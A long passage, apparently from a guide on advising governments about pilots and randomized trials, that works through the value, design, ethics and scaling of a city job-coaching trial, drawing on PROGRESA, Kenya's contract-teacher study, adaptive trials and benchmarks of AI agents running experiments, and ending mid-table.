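Suppose the city's trial shows that coaching raises employment by 4 points. Scaling the published A-values to the city's numbers gives a value of roughly £0.4 million for an identical second trial, slightly more than the £0.3 million cost of evaluation. However, the A-value leaves out benefits lost while waiting, which Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider reasonable only when the delay is short compared with the life of the policy. With the city's updated forecast of 3.7 points, waiting another year would forgo about £1.2 million. A second trial is worth only £0.7 million under the formula used for the first, so the city should stop testing and adopt coaching.

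### Many small tests or a few large ones

A firm or a large government department usually has many ideas and too few test subjects to test them all thoroughly. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, showed that the choice between many small tests and a few large ones depends on how rare very large effects are. If a few ideas are enormously better than the rest, the organisation should run many small tests, which will still detect those ideas, and missing the minor improvements does little harm. A few large tests are better when no idea is much better than the others, because a small test then seldom changes anyone's mind.

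A tail coefficient measures how quickly effects become rarer as they get larger. When the coefficient is 1, effects twice as large are about half as common, and when it is 4, they are a sixteenth as common. Under the paper's main assumptions, small tests are better when the coefficient is below 3. In 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each, the coefficient for the share of successful searches was 1.15. By the paper's calculation, running 20% more tests, with fewer users in each, would raise the expected gains by 18.49%. In a later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

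The best strategy can vary even within one firm. The coefficients for two long-run measures of Bing use were around 4, which favours large tests. An adviser should therefore ask what the firm wants to improve before recommending many quick tests. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), keeps the main conclusion about when small tests are better.

Nobody has shown that public programmes have tails like Bing's. The economic trials that Vivalt collected include a long tail of large benefits, but 36 papers on very different subjects can't establish how often a city's next idea will be exceptional. The Bing calculation also treats each extra test as free, whereas the city pays £0.3 million for every evaluation. A city may also run out of good ideas. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) warns that the average quality of ideas may fall as a firm tests many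 more.

The city could still gain from smaller trials even if none of its ideas were exceptional. Suppose it was considering four unrelated services, each with the same costs and forecast as coaching, and divided the 4,000 trial places among them. Each trial would have 500 people in each arm and a standard error of 3.1 points. Each would be worth £4.9 million, and all four together £19.4 million, compared with £6.7 million for one large trial of coaching. The three extra evaluations would cost £0.9 million. Smaller trials do well here because each forecast is so close to break-even that a rough result can change the decision.

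Small trials can also screen programmes for larger ones. Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026), in *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, studied programmes that must pass a significance test in a small trial before anyone funds a big one. They found that if the budget for the small trial is very tight, the trial should recruit only one group of similar people, chosen for a large expected effect, low recruitment costs and a good resemblance to everyone else. With a large budget, the trial should represent the whole population. An AI adviser that always recommends a representative pilot could therefore be wrong when money is short.

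### When a pilot is the wrong advice

In an emergency, the decision may have to be made before evidence is available. If a factory closes and 3,000 people lose their jobs this month, the results of a one-year trial will come too late to help them. *T*, the number of years left after the trial, is zero for them, and so is the trial's value. The adviser should recommend the available option with the best forecast, preferably one the city can stop, and suggest keeping records that will help after the next closure. If staff can't reach everyone in the first week, they can draw lots to decide whom to help first, which gives a comparison without adding any delay.

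Some changes are so cheap and easy to reverse that the city should make them without testing them first. Sending each jobseeker a reminder text might cost 5p, or £1,000 for all 20,000. One extra person in work every ten years would cover that, so a £0.3 million evaluation isn't worth paying for. The adviser should recommend sending the texts, watching attendance, and stopping if it falls. Large websites, by contrast, have reason to test even small changes, because each test costs them almost nothing and the average idea in the Bing experiments slightly reduced the share of successful searches.

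Strong existing evidence can also settle the question, as with the forecast of 6 points. The adviser should then recommend adopting the programme and checking that the service runs as planned, for example that coaches keep their appointments. If strong evidence shows that a programme fails or does harm, the adviser should recommend against it and not offer a pilot as a consolation. In both cases the evidence has to come from places similar enough to this one.

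Some effects appear only at full scale. People may ignore a new bus line until it connects with others, so a trial that gives 2,000 passengers access to one line can't show what a whole network would do. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) accepts that many questions in macroeconomics can't be answered by randomized experiments. If several towns are planning the same reform, the adviser can suggest choosing by lottery which towns go first. A single city has to rely on comparisons with similar places and on models of how passengers behave. The adviser should give a wide range for the effect, and advise building the parts that would be useful on their own before signing contracts for the rest.

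Other outcomes take decades to measure. A government that wants preschool to raise adult earnings can't wait twenty years to decide whether to fund it. The adviser should forecast the long-run effect from earlier outcomes, such as reading at age seven, and say how weakly these predict earnings. If the forecast favours the programme, the government could adopt it and, where places are short, assign them at random and follow the children who miss out as a comparison group. The government shouldn't delay the programme to wait for the results, though they would help a later government.

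### Objections to experiments

The most serious moral objection is that delay harms the people who wait. During the city's trial, 18,000 jobseekers would go without coaching, which according to the forecast would have put about 450 more of them in work a year later. That loss is real, but coaching all 18,000 would cost £5.4 million for benefits the city values at £4.5 million, so by its own valuation the city could do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Coaching also has a one-in-five chance of lowering employment.

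If the forecast were 6 points, the number would be 1,080 people, and a delay would be very hard to defend. A trial is easiest to justify when the city doubts whether the programme is worth having, or when it can't serve everyone yet. If it has only enough coaches for 2,000 people this year, choosing them by lottery makes no more people wait than any other method of filling those places, and is arguably fairer than first come, first served.

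A second objection is that pilots let politicians avoid decisions. A mayor who dislikes coaching can announce a pilot and quietly drop it once attention has moved on. This is not a strong reason to refuse the pilot in the city's case, because the alternative was to decline the programme. The pilot is worth its £0.4 million if there is more than a 6% chance that the council will act on a good result. If the forecast had favoured adoption, though, a pilot meant to stop the programme could have cost the city millions.

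A mayor who has already promised coaching can call the first phase a pilot and then expand it whatever the result. That would lose £4 million on average over the following four years, plus the cost of the trial. The pilot is better than declining only if the chance that the mayor will expand coaching regardless is below about 59%. The adviser should ask the council to commit in writing, before the trial, to expand coaching if the gain is above 3.1 points and to end it otherwise. Epanomeritakis and Viviano note that clinical trials and some funding agencies already use rules set in advance.

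Staff have their own interests too, so someone outside the coaching team should evaluate the coaching. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) observes that research on A/B testing largely ignores what happens when the people who propose a change also run the experiment.

People may also dislike an experiment even when they accept both of the policies it compares. Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people objected to a randomized comparison of two treatments, but not to giving everyone either treatment, even though neither was known to be better. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes this finding as the "A/B illusion".

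Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) soon disputed the result in *Experimentation Aversion*, pointing to what they saw as a statistical error. They tested seven of the original nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven when they corrected the error. In their own studies, people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition.

The choice of comparison can make a large difference. Suppose half of residents hate phone coaching and the other half hate group coaching. Each policy will get a middling average rating, but everyone will dislike an experiment that might assign them to the option they hate. The experiment will therefore get a lower average rating than either policy, even though nobody objects to experimenting itself.

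In 2023, Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies, ran six variations, and concluded that the aversion "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct repetition had reproduced the aversion perfectly, and that the variations had changed several things at once, such as asking people to rate several hospitals on six measures instead of one. The aversion seems to be real in at least some of the original scenarios, but nobody knows how often it would arise in a city's trial, so the adviser can suggest asking residents. It should also recommend telling them why there is a lottery and what the comparison group will still receive, because they would have good reason to object if they discovered the experiment later.

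The last objection is about what trials leave out. The economist Angus Deaton wrote in 2010 that evidence from randomized experiments "has no special priority". Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright later argued that a trial's result is little use elsewhere unless people understand why the programme worked. Lant Pritchett, a development economist, argues that enthusiasm for trials draws attention towards small programmes and away from national economic growth, which has done far more to reduce poverty. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* disagrees with Deaton, arguing that randomization has a special advantage because it removes the bias that arises when people choose their own treatment. But it agrees that randomization can't answer every question.

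Pritchett's argument is a good reason for an adviser not to steer a government toward problems just because trials on them are easy to run. It matters less once a city is already considering coaching. A local trial also avoids much of the problem Deaton and Cartwright describe, because the city will use the result where it ran the trial.

The city could still measure the wrong things, because employment after 12 months is easier to find in official records than the quality of the jobs or the strain of looking for work. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) recommends designing an experiment around the policy choice it will inform. Applied to Progresa, Mexico's programme of payments to mothers, this approach led to policies with graduation rates about 1.5 percentage points higher than the original experiment could have achieved.

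For coaching, the adviser should ask councillors which benefits they care about before the trial starts. If they value reduced anxiety among jobseekers at £50 per person coached, the break-even point falls from 3 points to 2.5, which is the forecast mean. Coaching would then be expected to break even on average, and the trial should include a short survey of anxiety.

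## Designing the pilot and its stages

An official who reads "run a pilot first" still doesn't know who will get coaching, whom to compare them with, or what result would justify paying for more. The adviser should put these details in writing before the trial starts. Once the results are in, people who want a particular answer can pick whichever group, date or outcome supports it. For job-search coaching, a short protocol could read:

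| Item | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does an offer of coaching raise the share of jobseekers in paid work 12 months later? |
| Lottery | 4,000 newly registered jobseekers, allocated one by one |
| Comparison | The 2,000 who lose the lottery keep the existing service |
| Main outcome | Any paid work in month 12, from official records |
| Sample size | 2,000 in each group, for a standard error of 1.55 points |
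| Duration | About ten weeks to enrol, then 12 months of follow-up |
| Harms to watch | Lost benefit payments, worse pay or hours, complaints about pressure |
| Decision rule | Expand if the gain is above 3.1 points, otherwise end |

Everyone who wins the lottery should count as coached, even those who never meet a coach. If the city counted only those who turned up, it would partly be measuring their motivation.

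The protocol needs a single main outcome because the more outcomes the city tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look like a success by chance. If the city tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and coaching affected none of them, there would still be a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

If 20,000 people register steadily over a year, enrolling 4,000 of them takes at least ten weeks, so the last results arrive after more than 14 months. Enrolling all 4,000 at once from people already registered would end the pilot sooner and save the city about £0.3 million. But those people have been out of work for longer, and coaching may help them more or less than it helps new registrants.

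A trial of this size can reveal common harms but may miss rare ones. If coaching seriously harmed one person in 1,000, there would be a 14% chance that none of the 2,000 people coached was harmed. The city therefore needs to give jobseekers and staff a way to report problems, as well as compare averages.

The rule should also specify when the city will change the programme instead of ending it. For example, if fewer than half of the lottery winners meet a coach, the city could fix the appointments system and repeat the trial once. Without a limit set in advance, supporters could blame poor delivery for every disappointing result.

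Before the trial, staff could try the service on about 50 people for six weeks. They would learn whether coaches keep their appointments and whether the city can match jobseekers to employment records. This stage needs no comparison group, because 50 people are far too few to show whether coaching works.

### How many people the trial needs

A trial has the usual 80% power, or chance of detecting an effect, when the effect is about 2.8 standard errors. With 2,000 people in each arm, the standard error is 1.55 points, so the effect must be about 4.3 points (2.8 × 1.55) for the trial to have 80% power. Detecting the break-even effect of 3 points with the same power takes about 4,200 people in each arm.

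If coaching really raised employment by 3 percentage points, the smaller trial would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result, so many evaluators would call it underpowered. But the city only has to choose between funding and declining, and even an insignificant result can move its forecast across the break-even point.

The formula used to value the trial puts the smaller version at £6.7 million before costs and the larger one at £7.2 million. The larger trial would also lose an expected £0.1 million on the extra coaching. The larger trial is the better choice if following each additional person costs less than about £90, which is likely if the city can use official records and unlikely if it has to send interviewers. If the city has only enough coaches for 2,000 people, it can run the smaller trial and still get 93% of the larger one's value.

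The city can also get a more precise estimate from the same 4,000 people. Some jobseekers are much more likely than others to find work with or without coaching, and adjusting for this removes some of the noise. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eight large social experiments in which such adjustment cut the variance by a median of about 25%. A cut of that size would lower the city's standard error from 1.55 to 1.34 points, as if it had recruited a third more people. The gain may be smaller for coaching, because finding work is a yes-or-no outcome, and the median reduction for such outcomes in a set of medical trials was only 5%.

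A language model can help by predicting each person's outcome from records such as a CV or an adviser's notes. Arbour and colleagues recommend adding these predictions to an ordinary regression, where useless predictions do essentially no harm. In their tests, the gains were modest, and larger when there was a lot of text.

The predictions can also be useful before the lottery. Gui and Kim (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Improve Experimental Design*, had GPT-4.1 predict how each participant would fare with and without the treatment. They then paired people with similar predictions and randomly chose which of the two to treat. In data from four past experiments, this would have cut the variance of the estimated effect by 10% to 50% compared with a simple lottery. Bad predictions would make the pairs less useful but wouldn't bias the result, since chance still decides who is treated within each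 pair. They could bias it if the model's predictions replaced the comparison group.

### Randomizing people, sites or starting dates

The city could hold its lottery in several ways, and sometimes it can't hold one at all.

| Design | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lottery | Staff can treat neighbours differently | The comparison group may pick up some of the treatment |
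| Lottery among applicants | Places are scarce | Shows the effect only on people who apply |
| Lottery among sites | The change affects a whole office | Needs many sites |
| Random starting dates (a *stepped wedge*) | Everyone will get the programme eventually | The comparison group disappears |
| Non-random comparison | Chance allocation is impossible | The groups may differ for other reasons |

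Randomizing sites is tempting because it is easier to run, but it can cost a great deal of precision. People at the same office face the same employers and staff, so their outcomes are somewhat alike. Suppose the city divides 40 sites of 100 people between the two groups, and the correlation between outcomes within a site is 0.02. That sounds negligible, but it means that employment rates vary between sites with a standard deviation of about 7 points. The variance of the estimate is multiplied by the *design effect*:

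1 + (people per site − 1) × correlation = 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98

The standard error rises by the square root of this, from 1.55 to about 2.7 points. The 4,000 people provide as much information as about 1,340 would in an individual lottery, and an effect must be at least 7.5 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Doubling the number of people at each site would lower the standard error only to 2.4 points, but doubling the number of sites would lower it to 1.9. The trial would still be worth about £5.3 million, but the city should now expand only if the measured gain exceeds 3.4 points, because it should trust a noisier result less.

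The usual reason to randomize sites instead of individuals is that staff may use the new methods on everyone. That has to be quite common to justify the loss of precision. If a fifth of the comparison group received coaching, the measured gap would shrink by a fifth. As long as the city recorded who was coached, it could correct for this by dividing the gap by 0.8, which would raise the standard error to 1.9 points. An individual lottery stays more precise than a lottery of these 40 sites until about 42% of the comparison group is coached, assuming coaching helps them as much as anyone else.

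With random starting dates, ten offices might begin coaching in January and ten more in each following quarter. The city would coach only new registrants. It could then compare people who registered in March at offices that had started with those who registered in March at offices that hadn't. The comparison should be within the same month because the job market may improve over the year. Every office would be coaching by the time the January group's 12-month results arrived, so this design suits a programme that the city has already decided to adopt. If expansion is to depend on 12-month results, the starting dates have to be more than a year apart.

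When a law or a minister rules out random assignment, the adviser can look for the next best comparison. If the city offers coaching to everyone whose risk score is above 60, it can compare people who scored 61 with people who scored 59, who should be much alike. It could also compare the change in employment among jobseekers at its own offices with the change in a nearby city, or match coached people with similar uncoached ones. Matching can't account for anything nobody recorded, such as a jobseeker's determination. The adviser should widen its forecast range to allow for this possible bias, which a larger sample wouldn't reduce.

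### PROGRESA

Mexico's PROGRESA is the best-known national programme that included a randomized trial. Behrman (2007), in *Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study*, describes how it began. In 1995 the Mexican economy suffered its worst fall in half a century, and the government was running 15 separate food subsidies. Some officials wanted to strengthen these, while others wanted to pay poor mothers cash if their children attended school and the family had regular health checks. The government tried out some components in 1995 and launched the programme in small rural communities in August 1997.

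The trial covered 506 communities, with more than 24,000 households. It randomly assigned 320 communities to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited about 18 months. The government couldn't have reached the whole country at once, so some communities would have had to wait even without a trial. Randomizing by community rather than by household also avoided paying one poor family and refusing its neighbour. This made the results less precise, but with 506 communities the loss was tolerable.

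The trial found clear benefits for health and schooling, with the largest enrolment gains at the start of secondary school. The government elected in 2000 kept the programme, renamed it Oportunidades, and extended the school grants to older pupils. Behrman interviewed 39 people and concluded that the evaluation had contributed significantly to the programme's survival and expansion, partly because the evaluator, a research institute in Washington, seemed independent of Mexican interests. Behrman discloses having been a consultant to that evaluation.

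PROGRESA expanded before its evaluation had produced results, though it is often cited as a model of testing before scaling. About 1.9 million families had joined by the end of 1998, the year the evaluators signed their contract. A bad result could have led the government to change or end the programme, but it would have come too late to prevent a large-scale launch. By the definition used here, this was a phased rollout rather than a staged one. An adviser that recommends "the PROGRESA model" to a city should say which part of the programme it means.

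The design also limited what researchers could learn. Barham couldn't use the trial to study infant mortality in *Providing a Healthier Start to Life* (2005) because the sample was too small for such a rare outcome. Once the waiting communities had joined, researchers could no longer use the trial to compare children who had the programme with children who never did. Later evaluators had to find new comparison groups by matching. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Improve Economic Outcomes in the Next Generation?* (2023), Parker and Vogl instead used differences in how fully the programme reached parts of Mexico in its early years. They found that childhood exposure added 1.4 years of schooling on average and improved women's work and living standards. The effects for men were smaller and harder to distinguish from a general tendency of poorer places to catch up, an explanation that random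 assignment would have ruled out.

Researchers have since tested at least 787 hypotheses on the programme's data, according to a survey summarised in the World Bank's *Weekly links September 15*. If none of the hypotheses were true, about 39 would still look significant at the usual threshold. The findings on health and education remain significant after a correction for this, but the survey casts doubt on papers that claim effects on gender issues and family size. A city that names paid work as its main outcome can still study anxiety or family life, but should treat any unexpected result there as an idea to test in the next trial.

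### Trials that adapt to early results

Sometimes the official has already decided to run a service and wants to know which version is best. To find out, they can use an adaptive trial, which enrols people in waves and assigns more people in later waves to the versions that have done well so far.

The oldest method, Thompson sampling, gives each version a share of the next wave equal to the current probability that it is the best. This benefits participants, but once a leader emerges, so few people are assigned to the other versions that the trial yields little more information about them. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, propose "exploration sampling", which makes each share proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is that probability. No version can get more than half of a wave, and close competitors get more of it.

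Precision Agriculture for Development, a charity that wanted to enrol rice farmers in India in a phone advice service, used exploration sampling to test six ways of calling them. The calls were in the morning or evening, with or without a text message beforehand, and went to 10,000 phone numbers in 17 waves. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered five questions. Calling at 10 am with a text an hour earlier had the highest success rate, 19.3%, and a 75% chance of being the best of the six. If there had been another wave, Thompson sampling would have given this version 75% of the calls, and exploration sampling about 45%. Over the whole trial, nearly 40% of the farmers got the best kind of call and fewer than 4% got the worst.

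In simulations based on three published experiments, exploration sampling with ten waves raised the chance of picking the best version from 93% to 99% in one case, from 75% to 82% in another and from 53% to 59% in the third. Most of the improvement in the first case came with two waves, which a city could manage much more easily than ten. The article contained a proof about how fast the expected loss from choosing a worse version shrinks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this part is false and has been withdrawn, but the simulations don't depend on it.

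The charity's trial couldn't show whether the advice helped farmers. To measure that kind of benefit, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) randomized the rollout of a digital advice service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* reports a modest increase in yields. Exploration sampling would suit this kind of question poorly, because it would soon assign hardly anyone to a comparison group that did badly, and the trial would then give an imprecise estimate of the gain over doing nothing.

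Adaptive trials also need quick results. The charity knew within a day whether a farmer had completed the call, but coaching takes a year to show its effect on employment. Adapting to an earlier outcome is risky, as a trial in Jordan shows. J-PAL's *Job Search Assistance for Syrian Refugees in Jordan* reports that researchers offered refugees and local jobseekers a small cash grant, information or psychological support. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) explains that their algorithm assigned more people to whichever option seemed to raise employment after six weeks, but always kept a minimum chance of assigning someone to each option. None of the options affected wage employment at six weeks. After two and four months, however, cash had greatly increased the refugees' employment and earnings.

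If the researchers had dropped cash at six weeks, they would have missed their most important finding. The city should therefore be willing to stop its trial early for harm, but not for a lack of early benefit. It can use an adaptive design for details with quick results, such as which invitation gets people to their first appointment, and keep the main lottery split 50/50.

### Whom to recruit when the trial is very small

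The city's 4,000 participants should resemble its jobseekers in general. When the budget is very tight, Li and colleagues favour single-group trials for programmes that must pass a second significance test, in a larger trial, before anyone adopts them.

In a tiny trial most of the variation is noise, so a good programme will usually fail the test. Recruiting only the people it is likely to help most makes the effect larger and improves its chances. A bad programme may also slip through, but the larger trial will probably catch it. Under their main assumptions, the best single group to recruit has the highest value of

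(weight × expected effect + how well the group's effect predicts everyone's) ÷ √(cost per recruit).

A group that costs four times as much to recruit therefore needs a numerator twice as large to rank equally in the formula. If all groups are likely to respond alike, the cheapest ranks highest, so the convenience samples that researchers often apologise for may be close to ideal.

Li and colleagues applied this to a programme that teaches pupils that ability can grow. They imagined that a pilot had preceded a real trial with 6,320 students, and divided schools into six types. A pilot with fewer than 323 students did best by recruiting only from the most promising type. With more than 823, a representative sample did better than recruiting only from that type, and from about 2,000 it was close to the best possible.

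These thresholds come from one set of assumptions about schools and shouldn't be copied to other programmes. The argument also depends on the significance test and the larger trial that follows. The city has neither, because it will adopt or reject coaching based on this trial alone. If it recruited only recent graduates and they gained 5 points, it might spend £6 million a year on people whom coaching doesn't help.

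### How well AI agents run experiments themselves

*Challenges in Statistics* notes that practical difficulties keep many researchers from running adaptive experiments, and suggests that AI agents could automate the more complex designs.

When *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) appeared, little evidence existed on how agents handle slow, costly experiments, but two benchmarks from October 2026 now provide some.

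Ding and Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, gave agents a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. Each crop takes 180 days, and an agent can't change the settings once it has planted, only destroy the crop and lose the money. At the end it recommends one set of temperatures, lighting and other settings, which the researchers score in weather the agent hasn't seen. They tested three low-cost models on 48 sites against a conventional optimisation program:

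| Method | Before experiments (€/m²) | After a year (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation program | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The models ended €3.99 to €5.60 below the program. After a year of experiments, their advice was about as good as a standard grower's setting, which is worth €29.34 and requires no experiments. The program had the advantage of starting from that setting, but it also improved more during the year.

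The models seem to have done poorly because they started in the wrong place and tried the wrong things. In at least 94% of their campaigns, they also waited for the whole first batch to finish before planting anything new, so they never used measurements from growing crops to choose the next ones. That probably wasn't why they did poorly, since the program did use such measurements and gained nothing from them. Misreading the results wasn't the main problem either, since the recommendations improved by at most €1.67 on average when Ding and Feng gave the models' evidence to the program's own method for choosing a final setting. An adviser planning a coaching trial could avoid some of the models' poor choices by starting from the best existing service instead of designing a new one.

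*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether experiments lead to better decisions. An agent must protect a simulated market from a crash, either by making indebted investors sell early or by placing a standing offer to buy. In some runs, it can first test both options on a laboratory copy of the market. After the agent chooses, the simulator carries out both options on a separate copy to show exactly how much worse the agent's choice was than the better option.

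In 24 new markets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 48 decisions without experiments and 48 with them. Its average regret was 57% lower with experiments, falling from 8.878 units to 3.785, and the 95% interval for the reduction was 1.0 to 9.5 units. Luna chose the better option 37 times with experiments and 30 times without. The records for two other versions of the model were too incomplete to use, but in an earlier exploratory round, all four models tested had lower regret with experiments.

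It is less clear whether Luna learned from the experiments themselves. When every test returned the same irrelevant result from another market, its regret still fell to 6.509, and chance could explain the difference between that and 3.785. General information about crashes may have provided part of the benefit. Luna also only chose from three ready-made tests, so the study provides little evidence about whether it could design a good one.

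Neither benchmark included the strongest current models or any human participants. Ding and Feng's simulated greenhouse isn't calibrated to a real one, and changing an assumption about heat considerably narrowed the gap between the models and the program. For now, an official can reasonably let an AI adviser draft a protocol and calculate the sample size, but should have an evaluator check which options it has chosen to test.

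### Recognising a bad pilot

Officials will also ask advisers to comment on pilots others have planned. Three faults are easy to spot, and any one of them can make the result worthless.

The most common flaw in a pilot is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose the city coaches 2,000 people and 44% are in work a year later, up from 40% the year before. If a new warehouse has raised the rate to 44% for everyone, coached or not, the coaching has achieved nothing. Governor Ribicoff made much the same mistake when he credited a crackdown on speeding with a fall in Connecticut's traffic deaths.

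Hand-picked sites can be just as misleading. With the variation between offices assumed above, the ten best of 40 would have employment rates nearly 9 points above the city's average even without coaching. The pilot can use offices with keen staff if a lottery decides who gets coached within them, but the result may not apply to the other 30.

A pilot can have a good comparison group and still lack a decision rule. Without one, supporters will call a measured gain of 2 points promising and opponents will say it isn't significant. The adviser can ask the official what result would end the programme. If no result would, the city is in effect planning a rollout and should budget for all 20,000 people.

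## Moving from a successful pilot to full rollout

Suppose the coaching trial finds that employment after 12 months is 5.0 percentage points higher among people who were offered coaching, with a standard error of 1.55. The adviser combines this with its original forecast (a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3) and gets a new estimate of 4.5 points. The council agreed beforehand to expand coaching if the measured gain was above 3.1 points, so the result meets its condition for expansion.

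But that rule assumed that a permanent service for all 20,000 jobseekers would work as well as the pilot. If coaching achieves only 60% of the pilot's effect after expansion, it will raise employment by about 2.7 points. That is below the 3-point break-even, so the city would lose about £0.6 million a year. Coaching pays for itself only if it achieves at least 67% of the pilot's effect.

### Why effects change with scale

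Part of any good result is luck, and picking the best of several results increases that part. If the city had instead split its trial places among four services, as in the earlier example, the service with the best result would show an average gain of about 6.9 points, but its true effect would average only 4.6. Lowering the coaching estimate from 5.0 to 4.5 already corrects for luck, so the adviser shouldn't correct for it again when estimating how much of the effect will remain in the full rollout.

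The pilot's location or year may also have been unusual. A famous trial of deworming tablets in Kenya took place during severe flooding. Hear This Idea's *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science* (2021) explains that hookworm infections may have been two or three times as common as normal, which would have given the tablets more infections to cure. Coaching could likewise work better during a hiring boom.

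Delivery often gets worse when a pilot expands. A pilot that enrols people for ten weeks can borrow the city's best coaches and have a senior manager supervise them, but a permanent service has to recruit from whoever applies, and good staff may be scarce. In Tennessee, a trial with almost 12,000 young children found that smaller classes raised test scores. When California spent a billion dollars on smaller classes, it needed about 25,000 new teachers, according to Hear This Idea. Many of those it hired were less able, and experienced teachers moved to new jobs in richer areas.

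A programme can also affect people outside it. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 people coached find work because of the coaching, but 20 of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people in the comparison group. Coaching then raises employment by 4 points in the coached group and lowers it by 1 point in the comparison group. The trial shows a gain of 5 points, but only 60 more people in the city have work, which is 3% of the number coached. A larger programme may cause more people to miss out on jobs, because more coached jobseekers compete for the same vacancies.

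### Contract teachers in Kenya

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced it would fund extra teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service. Earlier trials had found that such teachers raised test scores cheaply. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) used the program's pilot to test whether the government could do as well as a charity.

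The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. The Ministry of Education ran the programme in one group, the charity World Vision Kenya ran it in another, and the third got no extra teacher. Each school in the programme could hire one qualified teacher for up to 17 months and replace anyone who performed badly. The contracts were identical in the Ministry and World Vision groups. The researchers also varied the pay ($67 or $121 a month), who did the hiring, and whether the school's management committee learned how to supervise the teacher.

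In the charity's schools, scores in English and maths rose by 0.18 standard deviations compared with schools that had no extra teacher. In the ministry's schools they rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Those figures adjust for the schools' scores before the programme. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 SD for the charity and 0.12 SD for the ministry, and neither was statistically significant. Adjusting was reasonable because the ministry's schools happened to start ahead, but it lowers the ministry's effect from about 81% of the charity's to about 11%.

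The ministry had little trouble finding teachers. It filled the post at some point in 88% of its schools, compared with 86% for the charity. But its teachers waited an average of three months for their pay, while the charity's waited two. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that 85% of the ministry's schools had a monitoring visit, compared with 96% of the charity's.

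Politics probably did more damage. Four months after the pilot began, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for results. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government made all 18,000 permanent. The deal didn't cover teachers in the pilot, but 38% of those in the ministry's schools believed the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% in the charity's. Teachers who expect a permanent job anyway have less reason to impress the school. Bold and colleagues attribute about half of the gap between the ministry and the charity to this backlash. That estimate is rough because it relies on correlations between pupils' progress and their teachers' contact with the union or the new hires.

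The ministry did succeed with one version, in which it hired centrally, paid the higher salary and trained the committees. Scores rose by 0.53 SD, although the lottery had assigned only four schools to that version. The national programme left out the training, which was slow and expensive.

Before a pilot begins, an adviser should ask who will run the full service and recommend that the same organisation deliver at least part of the pilot. The adviser should also list the features that nobody may cut without another test. For a job-coaching programme, the list might include the number of jobseekers per coach. If the pilot uses temporary staff, the adviser should ask how unions will respond to hundreds of temporary staff in the full rollout.

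### Programmes that keep their effect

Governments can deliver programmes well. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, contract teachers raised test scores by about 0.15 SD, under conditions that Bold and colleagues consider arguably closer to those in their ministry schools. In Mexico, both the original trial of PROGRESA, which made payments to mothers, and Parker and Vogl's later study of the national programme found clear gains in schooling. The two studies used different measures and the later one wasn't randomised, so they don't show exactly how much of the effect remained at national scale. But the benefit was still large after the programme had reached millions of people.

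One likely reason is that expansion changed little, since the same government made the same kind of payment during the trial and afterwards. Cash is also easier to deliver well than teaching.

Payments of this kind also carry over unusually well from one place to another. Collins, in *Generalisability*, describes how Vivalt (2020) used 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of development programme to measure how well studies predict each other. For the median combination of programme and outcome, similar studies correctly predicted the direction of a new result only 61% of the time, and the typical error was 2.49 times the average effect. If past trials of a programme showed an average gain of 2 points, a forecast of 2 points for the next place would typically be wrong by about 5.

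When effects are small, a slight difference between places or some noise in a trial is enough to reverse the sign, so Hear This Idea goes too far in taking the 61% to mean that programmes with good evidence end up hurting people in almost 40% of new cases. Predictability also varies widely between programmes. The direction of the effect was predictable at least 90% of the time for bed nets on malaria and for conditional cash payments on school enrolment. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019), an earlier presentation of the research, puts microfinance and financial training only slightly above 50% for most outcomes.

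The adviser originally gave coaching an 80% chance of helping, and the forecast's standard deviation was only 1.2 times its mean. The median programme would not justify that much confidence. A neighbouring city that wants to copy the coaching should ask why job-search help would carry over better than most programmes.

The city that ran the trial has less to worry about because it will use the result in the same place, but delivery could still be a problem. Vivalt found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for study size.

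### What governments do with trial results

A good result is useless if nobody acts on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 American cities. The trials tested small changes to letters, emails and other messages, such as a simpler reminder to pay a fine. Two to six years later, the cities were using a tested message in 27% of cases. A policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) compares the adoption rates with what 118 researchers and practitioners had predicted:

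| Type of trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
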